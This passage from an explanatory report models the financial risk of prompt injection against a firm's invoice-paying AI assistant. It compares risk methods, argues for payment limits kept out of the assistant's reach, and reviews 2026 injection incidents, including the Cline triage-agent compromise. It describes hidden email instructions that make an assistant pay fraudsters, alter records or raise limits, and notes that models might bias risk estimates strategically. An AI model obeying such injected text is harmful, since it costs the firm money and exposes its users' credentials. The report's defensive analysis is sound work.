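Murray and colleagues arrange their factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it.

A simple network for the firm, with invented figures, has a node for the sender's skill and arrows from it to two others, which represent whether the email gets past the filter and whether the assistant then pays.

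| | Ordinary sender (95% of emails) | Skilled sender (5% of emails) |
|---|---|---|
| Email gets past the filter | 20% | 80% |
| Assistant pays, if the email gets past | 5% | 50% |
| False payment | 1% | 40% |

The overall chance of a false payment is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 2.95%

or $295,000 a year. An analyst who averaged each row first would multiply 23% by 7.25%, get 1.67% and expect to lose only $167,000. That calculation ignores the fact that the emails that get past the filter come disproportionately from the people who are best at fooling the assistant.

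The network can also work backwards from evidence. When staff discover a false payment, the probability that its sender was skilled rises from 5% to

(0.05 × 0.40) / 0.0295 = 68%

If another email arrives from the same sender, the chance that it leads to a payment is 0.68 × 0.40 + 0.32 × 0.01, or about 27%. The network therefore gives the firm a strong reason to block the sender, whereas a fixed success rate of 3% would give it no reason to treat that email differently from any other.

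Jackson and colleagues describe a proposal to set risk thresholds with networks of this kind. It concerns AI-enabled cyberattacks, so the firm would again be borrowing a method designed for a different problem. Regulators or developers would fix a limit in advance and use the network to estimate the probability that a threat crosses it. Crossing the limit would trigger a response, such as a mandatory audit or a pause in deployment. Defences are also nodes, so an analyst can see how much each one lowers the probability. The firm, for example, might suspend automatic payments if the chance of losing more than $500,000 in a year exceeds 5%.

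The proposal has acknowledged limits. Arrows in a standard Bayesian network can't form a loop, but attackers and defenders respond to each other. Using separate nodes for each month would avoid this problem but require many more probabilities. Probability tables also grow quickly, and a yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 entries. Experts would have to supply most of those entries, with little past data to guide them. If one expert's answers put the firm's chance of a $500,000 loss at 2% and another's put it at 12%, the decision to suspend payments depends on which expert the firm asked.

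### Simulating the attacker's choice

Some probabilities in such a network describe attackers' decisions. Game theory is the standard way to analyse decisions that depend on what an opponent decides. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. To calculate one, analysts usually assume common knowledge, meaning that each player knows the others' beliefs and aims, knows that the others know theirs, and so on.

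Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, consider this assumption unrealistic in security, where opponents hide what they want and know. They add that game theory tends to recommend expensive protection because it assumes opponents will do the most damaging thing possible, though many are less ruthless or calculating. A game may also have several equilibria, with no clear way to choose among them.

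Adversarial risk analysis is a Bayesian alternative to game theory that models the problem from one player's point of view. The defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's aims, resources and beliefs, works out what the attacker would do in each case, and chooses the response with the best expected outcome.

Banks and colleagues separate three kinds of uncertainty in this problem. Whether a particular email fools the assistant is aleatory uncertainty; what the fraudster wants, knows and can afford is epistemic uncertainty; and how the fraudster reasons is concept uncertainty. Some fraudsters send everyone the same message, others choose the best message against the filter they expect, and a few may consider how the firm will try to predict them. Each extra round of reasoning adds more unknown quantities for the defender to estimate, but experiments suggest that people rarely go beyond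 the second round, except in highly structured games such as chess.

A spam filter trained on messages whose senders were not trying to fool it can lose accuracy when a spammer chooses words to evade it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues tested a standard filter on a public collection of emails, then let the spammer add one word that is common in legitimate mail and rare in spam. Averaged over 100 random splits of the data, the filter's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%, and the share of spam it missed rose from 19% to 50%.

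Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, correct for this by asking which original messages an attacker could have turned into the one that arrived:

P(message seen | hostile) = sum over originals of P(original | hostile) × P(attacker turns it into the message seen)

Here is how the correction could work for invoices, with invented figures. One invoice in ten is false. In past data, 80% of genuine invoices and 5% of false ones quote a valid order number. A filter that takes these figures at face value gives an invoice with a valid number a 0.7% chance of being false:

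(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.7%

Fraudsters could start adding valid numbers, so the firm simulates 1,000 of them. Each has different beliefs about how much the number will help and what it will cost to find one. A fraudster who expects it to raise the chance of a $5,000 payment from 2% to 6% stands to gain $200, and will add it if finding one costs $100. A fraudster who expects a rise to only 3% stands to gain $50 and won't bother. If 600 of the 1,000 decide to add a number, the share of false invoices that carry one becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6, or 62%, and the calculation changes to

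(0.1 × 0.62) / (0.1 × 0.62 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 7.9%

Checking such an invoice by hand saves the firm about $35 on average when the probability of fraud is 0.7%, and almost $400 when it is 7.9%, so a $100 check is now worth making. Under common knowledge, the firm would know what the fraudster would do, so the 60% would have to be 0% or 100%.

The hardest part to model is the fraudster's opinion of the filter. It depends on what the fraudster thinks the firm expects, which depends on what the firm thinks the fraudster will do, and so on without end. Naveiro and colleagues suggest stopping at the level where the analyst has no more information and using a vague distribution there. This makes the calculation possible, but the answer then depends partly on a distribution chosen for lack of anything better.

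### Cox's objection

In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, which US officials used for terrorism. The firm's formula has the same form. Cox argued that multiplying the three factors ignores how they depend on one another, and that an attack is a decision, not a chance event like a pump failure. The probability of an attack depends on what the attacker learns, which may include what the defender did after reading the risk analysis.

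Gerald Brown and Cox took the argument further in 2011. Even perfectly calibrated experts can mislead the defender, they wrote, because attackers act on information that the experts don't have. Imagine that a fraudster knows ten tricks, and that the firm's expert correctly gives each a 10% chance of working on the assistant. A fraudster who picks one at random succeeds 10% of the time. One who can buy the same assistant and try all ten in private will use whichever works, and the chance that at least one does is

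1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

if the tricks succeed or fail independently. The expert made no mistake about any of the tricks, yet the firm's estimate is too low by a factor of more than six.

In 2010, Barry Ezell and colleagues defended a role for probabilities, arguing that no single method was likely to be enough for terrorism and that probabilistic models could work alongside others. Adversarial risk analysis is a more specific reply because it calculates the attacker's behaviour from a model of the attacker's decision instead of asking an expert for it directly. An analyst who included the private testing would arrive at 65%.

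That reply seems right, but it requires the analyst to think of the private testing and have a list of the tricks. Cox's objection is still strong against the simpler practice of asking experts how likely an attack is and treating their answer as a fixed property of the world.

### Scoring schemes

Few organisations can spend a month of experts' time on one scenario, so many use a score instead. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a long-established standard, rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. OWASP is developing an equivalent for AI, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which focuses at first on AI agents. Jackson and colleagues list it at version 0.8.

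FRAME, which Avishag Shapira and colleagues published in August 2025, deals specifically with attacks on machine learning. It rates the risk from different attacks using the setting in which the system operates, the characteristics of each attack technique and the results of earlier research. A language model helps tailor the assessment to the system.

Scores like these help assessors decide what to examine first and make them ask the same questions about every system. But a flaw with a score of 8 is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one with a score of 4, and neither score measures how often an attack will succeed, so the firm can't multiply a score by 2,000 emails to get a loss in dollars.

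Combining scores can hide which of two risks is larger. Suppose an assessor rates one flaw 9 for ease of attack and 3 for damage, and another 3 for ease and 9 for damage. Both flaws average 6. But if ease scores of 9 and 3 mean a 10% and a 0.1% chance of success, and damage scores of 9 and 3 mean losses of $1 million and $1,000, the expected loss per attempt is $100 for the first flaw and $1,000 for the second. Cox showed in 2008 that risk matrices, the coloured grids that combine a rating for likelihood with one for severity, can likewise rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

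### Checking the estimates

An explicit model is useful because people can argue with its parts. If two managers disagree about the expected loss from the assistant, they can use the model to see whether they differ over the number of fraudsters or over the success rate. The firm can then test the success rate.

It can also combine expert opinion with the results. Suppose an expert's best estimate is 3%, held with about as much confidence as if they had watched 100 emails and seen three succeed. The red team then sends 400 emails, and two succeed. A Beta distribution makes the update simple:

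(3 + 2) / (100 + 400) = 1%

The evidence has moved the estimate most of the way to the red team's 0.5%. However, the update treats all 500 emails, real and imaginary, as samples from the same population. If fraudsters change their methods next month, the firm may have to discard most of that evidence.

Experts have more trouble learning from experience in this field than in many others. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but an expert who estimates how an unreleased AI model will affect crime may never get a clear answer. As a substitute for this feedback, Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. One expert estimated that AI would reduce a factor to a third of its baseline, apparently without taking the baseline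 into account. Agreement with the group is a weak test of accuracy, since the whole group may be wrong.

Widening the ranges of doubtful estimates, the usual remedy, doesn't correct a mistake in the structure of a model. If the firm has left out a route of attack, such as calendar invitations, wider ranges elsewhere don't add the losses from it. Leaving out a connection between factors can also make the estimated loss too low. For example, the firm might get 1,000 hostile emails with a 1% success rate in half of all years, and 3,000 with a 5% success rate in the other half, when word has spread that the assistant is easy to fool. The true average would be 80 false payments a year, but a simulation that draws the number of emails and the success rate independently would give an average of 60, which understates the loss by $100,000 a year.

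Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues reported on in September 2026 raised the same problem. Most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the others. But five parameters form 10 possible pairs and ten parameters form 45, so estimating the connection between every pair can add more uncertainty than it removes.

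The 22 participants identified validation as one of the least developed parts of the field. Validation usually means comparing predictions with what happened, as insurers do with floods. This is impossible for AI catastrophes, because none has occurred and the models are meant to help prevent them. The participants suggested partial checks instead. Analysts can vary each input to see whether the conclusion changes, or check whether the same factors stay most important when different experts supply the numbers. They can also test one piece of a model in an experiment, for instance by measuring how much an AI model helps novice hackers. The first two checks can show that a model is unstable, but not that it is correct.

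Simulated experts could make elicitation much cheaper, but the report calls it circular to have language models estimate the risks of language models. It also says that more capable models might bias their answers strategically.

The firm can check its predictions more easily than someone modelling a catastrophe, because it receives thousands of invoices a year and will eventually discover many of the false payments. If it predicted 60 false payments and counted 90, the difference would be about four times the standard deviation expected from chance, so something in the risk model must be wrong. The participants also recommended recording the assumption and evidence behind each number. The firm would then know which estimates to revisit when its supplier replaces the underlying model, without waiting for an annual review.

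They also expected the field to need several models with different assumptions instead of a single best one. Such models can give different estimates of a loss and still lead to the same decision. Suppose one model estimates the firm's loss at $50,000 a year and another at $500,000. If a payment limit prevents more of the loss than a second filter does in both models, the firm can choose the limit without knowing which model is more accurate.

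## Models that use bounds instead of precise probabilities

Several risk analysis methods help people find choices that, like the payment limit, remain sound under very different estimates. Some use a range for the attack success rate instead of a single figure, and others don't require a success rate.

### Six levels of analysis

*Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) distinguishes six levels of detail for treating uncertainty, from 0 (crudest) to 5 (most detailed). The table applies them to the firm's invoice assistant, which receives 2,000 hostile emails a year. The firm loses $5,000 each time one succeeds.

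| Level | What the analyst provides | Invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The name of a hazard | A hostile email could lead to a false payment |
| 1 | The worst case | Every email succeeds, and the firm loses $10 million a year |
| 2 | A plausible upper limit | 90% succeed, and the firm loses $9 million |
| 3 | A best estimate | 3% succeed, and the firm loses $300,000 |
| 4 | A risk curve, which gives the chance of losing more than any given amount | If the rate is 3%, the firm has about a 9% chance of losing more than $350,000 |
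| 5 | A family of risk curves, with a weight for each | One curve for each possible success rate, weighted by how likely that rate is |

Each level requires stronger evidence than the one below it. The firm has records of hostile emails and past frauds, so it could draw reasonable curves for the number of attempts and the loss per success. The success rate is harder to estimate. Published tests of a single model gave rates from 0.05% to 27%, so a best estimate depends heavily on which test the firm picks. For level 5, the firm would also need to say how likely each rate is. Experts can supply those probabilities, but fraudsters who have tested the assistant in private may have more accurate ones.

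A plausible upper limit is easier to justify. The adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues tested beat most defences more than 90% of the time, and fraudsters with a private copy of the assistant might succeed as often, so the firm can't rule out a success rate of 90%. It can't rule out 0.1% either, since most fraudsters may be unskilled. The expected loss could therefore be from $10,000 to $9 million a year, and the assistant stops paying for itself at a success rate of 5%.

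The evidence therefore supports level 2 for the success rate. The firm can still draw the curves of level 5 if it doesn't claim to know their weights.

### Probability boxes

Without weights, all the firm can use is the outer edge of the family of curves. Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003), in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, call the area inside that edge a probability box, or p-box. It consists of two functions, L and U, such that for every amount x

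L(x) ≤ P(loss is at most x) ≤ U(x)

If the firm were sure that the success rate lay between 0.1% and 3%, its chance of losing more than $350,000 in a year would be between almost zero and 9%. The firm wouldn't need to say which rates within the range were more likely.

An analyst can build a p-box from several kinds of evidence. In the example above, the analyst knows the shape of the distribution but doesn't know one of its parameters. Sometimes the analyst knows only a few facts about a quantity, such as that a successful attack costs the firm between nothing and $50,000, and $5,000 on average. Whatever the shape of the distribution, at most one success in five can then cost $25,000 or more, because a larger share would push the average above $5,000. The analyst can also start from measurements. With a random sample of 100 past frauds, the analyst can be 95% confident that the measured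 curve for loss per fraud lies within about 14 percentage points of the true curve at every amount.

Analysts can combine p-boxes even when they don't know how the quantities depend on each other. A simple example is the range of 0 to 5% for the share of emails that get past three filters.

Evidence may also come as ranges that overlap. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a theory for this in the 1960s and 1970s, in which the analyst gives a probability to each range without dividing it among the values inside. Suppose the firm's analyst gives a probability of 50% to a success rate between 0.1% and 3%, 30% to a rate between 1% and 10%, and 20% to a rate between 10% and 90%. The chance that the rate exceeds 5% is then at least 20%, because only the last range lies wholly above 5%, and at most 50%, because the middle range lies partly above it. The expected loss is between $235,000 and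 $2.25 million. The analyst still has to choose three exact probabilities, which are as open to dispute as an expert's.

Ferson and colleagues use a definition by the statistician Peter Walley to explain what it means for an event to have a probability between 10% and 60%. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the assistant makes a false payment this month. A manager who knows little about the assistant might buy the ticket for no more than 10 cents and sell it for no less than 60 cents. Those prices are the manager's lower and upper probabilities, and Walley considered it rational to leave a gap between them. He also pointed out that bounds make sense even if no stable distribution exists, for instance because the process keeps changing. This makes bounds suitable for modelling attackers who change their methods, provided the bounds are wide enough to cover the new methods.

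Bounds that wide may be useless. If the success rate could be anything from 0.1% to 90%, the firm's chance of losing more than $350,000 is between 0 and 100%. The range also widens with each further uncertain factor. If the firm might receive 1,000 to 4,000 hostile emails and lose $1,000 to $50,000 from each one that succeeds, its expected loss is between $1,000 and $180 million.

Wide bounds can also make two options look impossible to rank when they are not. Consider a filter that costs $20,000 a year and stops half of the attacks that would have succeeded. The firm's annual cost is $10,000 to $9 million without the filter, and $25,000 to $4.52 million with it. These ranges overlap, but both depend on the same unknown success rate, so the firm can compare the two costs at each possible rate. The filter is worth buying whenever the rate exceeds 0.4%, so the firm only needs to judge whether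 the rate is above that threshold.

### Preparing for the worst

A cautious firm can instead compare the worst cases. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proposed the maximin rule, under which you find the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is best:

choose d to maximise the minimum, over all s, of f(d, s)

Here d is the decision, s is the unknown state of the world, and f is the reward. The rule requires a list of possible states but no probabilities.

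Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, illustrates maximin with sealed envelopes. One contains either $201 or $202. Another contains either $2 or one of five much larger sums, from about $100,000 to $500 million. Anyone who follows maximin prefers the first envelope, because the second might contain only $2. Sniedovich calls the rule extremely conservative and warns that it can lead people to pay far too much for protection.

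The firm's worst outcome is a net loss of $8.5 million if it uses the assistant and zero if it doesn't. Maximin therefore requires the firm to give up the assistant, even though it would gain $490,000 a year if the true success rate were 0.1%. The same reasoning would rule out letting employees pay invoices, since fraudsters could conceivably fool them every time too.

Worst-case reasoning is more helpful when the defender can be unpredictable. Imagine that fraudsters can submit invoices by email, where a success costs the firm $5,000, or through a supplier website, where it costs $20,000. Staff have time to check only one of the two each day, and they catch every false invoice in whatever they check. If they always check the website, fraudsters will use email and take $5,000 per attempt. If they choose at random each morning, and pick the website 80% of the time, the expected loss is the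 same either way:

email: 0.8 × $5,000 = $4,000

website: 0.2 × $20,000 = $4,000

No other schedule gives a lower worst case. Researchers call problems of this kind security games. In 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program based on them, to randomise checkpoints and dog patrols. In the simple version above, the firm doesn't have to guess what attackers want, because it assumes they will do as much damage as they can. But it needs a complete list of the ways in and the loss from each.

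### Info-gap analysis

Maximin also requires the analyst to specify a worst case, which may be a guess. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap analysis, in which the analyst instead starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong it could be before the result becomes unacceptable.

The inputs are the estimate, the lowest acceptable gain r, and a family of ranges that grow around the estimate. For a success rate estimated at 3%, the family could be

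U(α) = all rates that differ from 3% by no more than α × 3%

The robustness of an option is the largest α for which its gain stays at or above r throughout U(α). If the firm only wants to avoid a loss, the assistant is acceptable up to a rate of 5%. Its robustness is (5 − 3) / 3, or 0.67, so the 3% estimate can be wrong by up to 67% without causing a loss.

Now suppose the supplier also sells a stricter assistant, which saves only $280,000 a year but has an estimated success rate of 1%. On the best estimates, the ordinary assistant gains $200,000 a year and the stricter one $180,000. But the stricter one avoids a loss as long as the success rate is no higher than 2.8%, which gives it a robustness of 1.8. A firm that uses info-gap analysis to avoid a loss would choose it despite the lower expected gain. If the firm needed a gain of at least $190,000, it would choose the ordinary assistant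 instead, because the stricter one falls short even if the estimate is exactly right.

Sniedovich objects that the method explores only the neighbourhood of the estimate. When uncertainty is severe, the estimate is likely to be poor, so its neighbourhood may be far from the truth. He proves that enlarging the full range of possibilities doesn't change the robustness of the best option, as long as that range extends slightly beyond the region the analysis has covered. In his example, an investor divides money between two assets. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the method puts 60% into the first asset, with a robustness of 7.2. If they are 20 and 20, it splits the money equally, with a robustness of 14.1. An investor who can't tell which estimate is better has no reason to prefer either allocation.

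Ben-Haim (2010) replies that the ranges usually grow without limit, so the analysis is not confined to a small region. He adds that the analysis does not assume the estimate is right, since its purpose is to find out how wrong the estimate can be. He also cites theorems showing that, under certain conditions, any change that increases robustness also increases the probability of an acceptable outcome, even though that probability is unknown.

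They also disagree about whether the method is new. Sniedovich shows that it is a special case of maximin in which the analyst chooses α along with the option. Ben-Haim points out that it can lead to a different choice from ordinary maximin with a fixed range. If both estimates could be wrong by 50%, maximin would choose the stricter assistant, whose worst case is a gain of $130,000 rather than $50,000, but the ordinary assistant would still be more robust for a firm that needs $190,000. These claims are compatible, because Sniedovich's is about the method's mathematical form and Ben-Haim's is about the decisions it leads to. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* (2010) equates the method's robustness with an older measure, the radius of stability. Sniedovich (2022) repeats both of his objections, which he dates to 2006.

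The objection about locality matters more to the firm, because the ordinary assistant's robustness depends heavily on the starting estimate. It is 0.67 from an estimate of 3%, 49 from 0.1%, and zero from 8.5%. Each estimate is compatible with at least one published test. The break-even rate is 5% whichever estimate is used, so it is a better figure to give to management. Ben-Haim's question is a good one, but answering it doesn't establish whether the true rate is above or below 5%.

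### A limit on the total loss

The firm can stop trying to estimate the rate and change the assistant so that the rate matters less. Separate software adds up all payments the assistant makes without human approval and stops such payments when they reach $400,000 in a year. Staff approve all other payments, which costs the firm $60,000 in staff time. Genuine payments also count towards the limit, because software that could recognise the false ones would block them.

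If every attack succeeds, the firm loses no more than the $400,000, so its gain is at least

$500,000 − $60,000 − $400,000 = $40,000

The table compares the assistant with and without these controls.

| Attack success rate | Expected loss without controls | Gain without controls | Gain with controls (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $490,000 | $430,000 |
| 3% | $300,000 | $200,000 | $140,000 |
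| 5% | $500,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| 90% | $9 million | −$8.5 million | $40,000 |
| 100% | $10 million | −$9.5 million | $40,000 |

A firm that follows maximin can now use the assistant, because a gain of $40,000 is better than no gain. The controls also do well under a milder rule, minimising the greatest regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. Regret is the difference between what you got and what you could have got with hindsight. With the controls, the firm's greatest regret is $60,000, the cost of approvals it turned out not to need. Without the assistant, its regret could reach $490,000, and with an uncontrolled assistant, more than $8 million.

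A manager who was sure that the rate was below 4% could save up to $60,000 a year by leaving out the controls. But that manager would have to defend a claim about attackers, whereas the $40,000 figure depends only on facts about the firm's own systems and staff.

Limiting the size of each payment wouldn't be enough. With a limit of $5,000 per payment and a success rate of 90%, 2,000 emails would still cost the firm $9 million, and 20,000 would cost it $90 million. If the firm lowered the limit to $1,000, a fraudster could split one false invoice into five. Sending another email costs almost nothing, so a limit per message or per payment lets the attacker determine the total loss. A limit per supplier has the same weakness if fraudsters can pose as new suppliers.

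Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for the remaining risks. The firm can likewise rely on the limit to protect it from disaster, and a rough estimate of the success rate is then good enough to decide whether a $20,000 filter is worth buying.

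### Searching for ways the plan could fail

The $40,000 guarantee also depends on assumptions, and the firm should look for conditions in which they fail. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making as a systematic way to do this. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes it as a way to use computation to make better decisions rather than better predictions.

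The analysts and decision-makers first agree on the goals, options, uncertainties and a model that connects them. The analysts then run a proposed plan through the model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They use a search program to look for simple conditions that separate the runs in which the plan fails from those in which it succeeds. The decision-makers use these conditions to revise the plan, and the analysts test it again.

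An early study compared carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology. The researchers used a model with 30 uncertain inputs to generate 1,611 futures that all matched the historical record from 1950 to 2000 but differed by up to a factor of ten in emissions by mid-century. A tax combined with a subsidy generally did better than a tax alone, except when climate damage was small or new technology spread easily. While the researchers wrote up the results, they had a computer search for futures that would contradict this conclusion, and it found none.

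The firm's model can be very simple. If attackers use up the whole limit, then

gain = saving − cost of approvals − limit − false payments that staff approve

The plan loses money if the saving falls below $460,000, if approvals cost more than $100,000, or if staff approve nine false payments of $5,000. Approvals could well cost more than that in a bad year, because if fraudsters exhaust the limit in January, staff have to approve every payment until December. Combinations of small changes are easier to overlook. The plan still makes money if the saving falls to $475,000 or if staff approve four false payments, but if both happen the firm loses $5,000.

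The firm could respond by lowering the limit to $300,000. If that raised the cost of approvals to $90,000, the minimum gain would be $110,000, which leaves room for some mistakes. In a year with few attacks, the firm would be $30,000 worse off than under the original plan.

The share of runs in which a plan succeeds is not the probability that it will succeed. A plan may make money in 95% of the runs only because the analyst chose few difficult ones. The search also can't find a failure that the model leaves out. The formula above covers only stolen money, so no number of runs would reveal that the assistant might send a fraudster the firm's client list. For more complicated problems, building the model can cost more than many organisations can afford.

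### Hazards without a failed part

The firm also needs to know whether the limit will work during an attack. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes how to find reasons it might not, without using probabilities. The premise of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, its legs unfolded and its sensors produced a false signal, as engineers knew such sensors would. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. No component had failed, so a fault tree of component failures would not have included the accident.

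Leveson and Thomas argue that failure probabilities make sense for parts that break at random but not for software or people. Software does the same thing whenever the same conditions arise. An attacker can create those conditions on purpose, which makes a failure rate even less meaningful.

The analysis has four steps. The first is to list the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, such as the firm paying money it doesn't owe. The second is to draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, with commands going down and feedback coming back up. The third is to ask how each command could be unsafe, and the fourth is to work out what could cause that. A command can be unsafe in four main ways, which the table applies to the command that stops unapproved payments.

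| How the command can be unsafe | Example for the payment limit |
|---|---|
| It doesn't come when needed | The software misses payments in foreign currencies, so the total never reaches the limit |
| It comes when it shouldn't | The software counts a refund as a payment and blocks genuine suppliers |
| It comes too late | The total updates overnight, and fraudsters collect $2 million in one evening |
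| It ends too soon | The count returns to zero on 1 January, in the middle of an attack |

None of these requires a broken component, and each leads to a design rule. For example, the software should check the total before every payment and count the last 12 months instead of the calendar year.

The last step also shows how an attacker might disable the controls. If the assistant writes the payment records from which the software calculates the total, an instruction hidden in an email could make it record smaller amounts. If it can change the firm's settings, an instruction could make it raise the limit. If staff approve payments after reading only the assistant's summary, an attacker who deceives the assistant also deceives the staff. In each case, the firm could lose $9 million despite the $400,000 limit. To make the limit reliable, the firm has to use technical means to keep the records,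 the settings and the approval screen out of the assistant's reach.

Touzet and colleagues apply STPA to the release of a large language model. In their example, the danger again comes from an automated checker and a human together. The checker approves a disguised request for a dangerous biological protocol, and the human who could overrule it responds too late.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, along with many others, and took less time and money. Leveson developed the method, so she is not a neutral judge of it. STPA's results also depend on the diagram, so an analyst who forgets that the assistant reads calendars will miss the attacks that arrive through them. Because STPA gives no likelihoods, the firm can't use it to decide whether to spend its next $20,000 on faster updates to the total or on a better approval screen.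 That decision requires at least a rough idea of how much each would reduce the firm's losses.

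## Managing the risk in practice

To judge what a defence is worth, the firm also needs to know how often criminals attack systems like its own. Researchers disagree about how serious the threat is, partly because they have different attacks in mind.

### Whether attackers bother

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most organisations can do without robust models. Training a model to be robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs and can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

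They use a simple model to work out how much accuracy is worth giving up. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of its inputs that are attacks, and k the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model is wrong about attacks only as often as about anything else. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models break even when the robust one is less accurate by

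z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

If A is 95%, p is 1% and k is 1, then z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. If an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model can be 8.7 points less accurate and still break even, and at 100 times it can be 48 points less accurate. Raff and his co-authors accept that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a borrower moves the money from a fraudulent loan out of the courts' reach. If the firm's assistant wrongly queries a genuine invoice, it might waste $50 of staff time, compared with $5,000 for a false payment, so k would be 100. By their formula, the firm should want a robust assistant, if one could be built.

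Their argument about frequency is more persuasive. In the version published in 2025, Raff and colleagues review eight documented cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS. In most, the attacker had an easier way to get the same result, or the victim could have stopped the attack without changing the model. For example, criminals took $77 million by using stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a face recognition system that a Chinese tax office used to validate invoices. Raff and colleagues suggest a better identity check, such as a cryptographic key issued in person. Robust models seemed most useful where thieves had already stolen data, or where customers had a copy of the product and could take it apart, as with the antivirus program Cylance.

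Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, for adversarial examples and found none. They also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector had been unsure about some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of those pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a few of the others and found tricks that criminals had used for decades.

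Skilled attackers don't necessarily need algorithms. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last of the top four to finish. The third-placed team used 608 and was the first to finish. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that counting queries leaves out the time people spend. Only three of the 88 adversarial machine learning papers they reviewed gave any cost in dollars.

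Outsiders rarely have the access needed to compute gradients for a company's network intrusion detector, according to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026). *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds that attacks on image classifiers work less well against commercial cloud services than would be expected from published success rates of over 95%. But a lack of known cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare, since victims may not recognise them. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that some real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

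### Prompt injection in 2026

Raff and colleagues left out cases that relied on human effort alone, such as Twitter users teaching Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist messages. The same rule would exclude many prompt injections, because anyone who can write an email can write one. Prompt injection is so easy that it is the kind of method Apruzzese and colleagues would expect criminals to use.

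In April 2026 Google reported on a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Google searched for typical phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and had people check the results. Many of the injections were pranks or attempts to make assistants recommend a business. The malicious ones were mostly crude, but their number rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive leaves out most social media, and the search would have missed injections with unusual wording.

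Other companies found more determined attempts. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, reported a page advertising a scam that contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. The team knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working ad checker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security firm Zscaler discovered, one of which used fake software documentation to run a payment scam. According to Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, criminals now advertise injection tools on closed forums. IT Brief New Zealand reports that prices start at about $150 a month, although most attackers still prefer to deceive people. At that price, a fraudulent payment of $5,000 would cover almost three years' subscription.

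An incident in February 2026 affected thousands of users. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the company, which makes a coding assistant, had set up an AI agent to sort problem reports. Anyone could submit a report, and the agent could run commands. On 1 January, the security researcher Adnan Khan warned Cline that instructions in a report's title could take over the agent and eventually expose the credentials for publishing Cline's software. Cline did not act until Khan published the flaw on 9 February. It then removed the agent within 30 minutes, but deleted the wrong credential and left the exposed one active.

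Eight days later, somebody used that credential to publish a version of Cline that also installed another AI agent, OpenClaw. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Cline says that OpenClaw is legitimate software and that nobody took any user data, but somebody with the same access could have installed something much worse. The AI Incident Database now lists the case.

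Confirmed victims are still rare. In May 2026 Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) counted only a handful, and the fake invoices that Sublime Security caught in October are evidence only of an attempt. The evidence therefore supports Raff and colleagues' position for a model that only staff can reach, or one whose attacker has an easier route to the same goal, but much less for an agent that reads strangers' messages and can spend money or run commands. Raff and colleagues also make exceptions, recommending that banks, governments and companies whose models other firms build on treat robustness as a priority.

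The firm can't use these reports to forecast attacks on its inbox, because they describe web pages and software. But it can check how growth in attacks would affect its budget. A rise of 32% every three months would triple the number of attacks in a year. If the firm received 6,000 hostile emails instead of 2,000 and 3% succeeded, it would expect to lose $900,000, far more than the assistant saves.

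### The British government's advice

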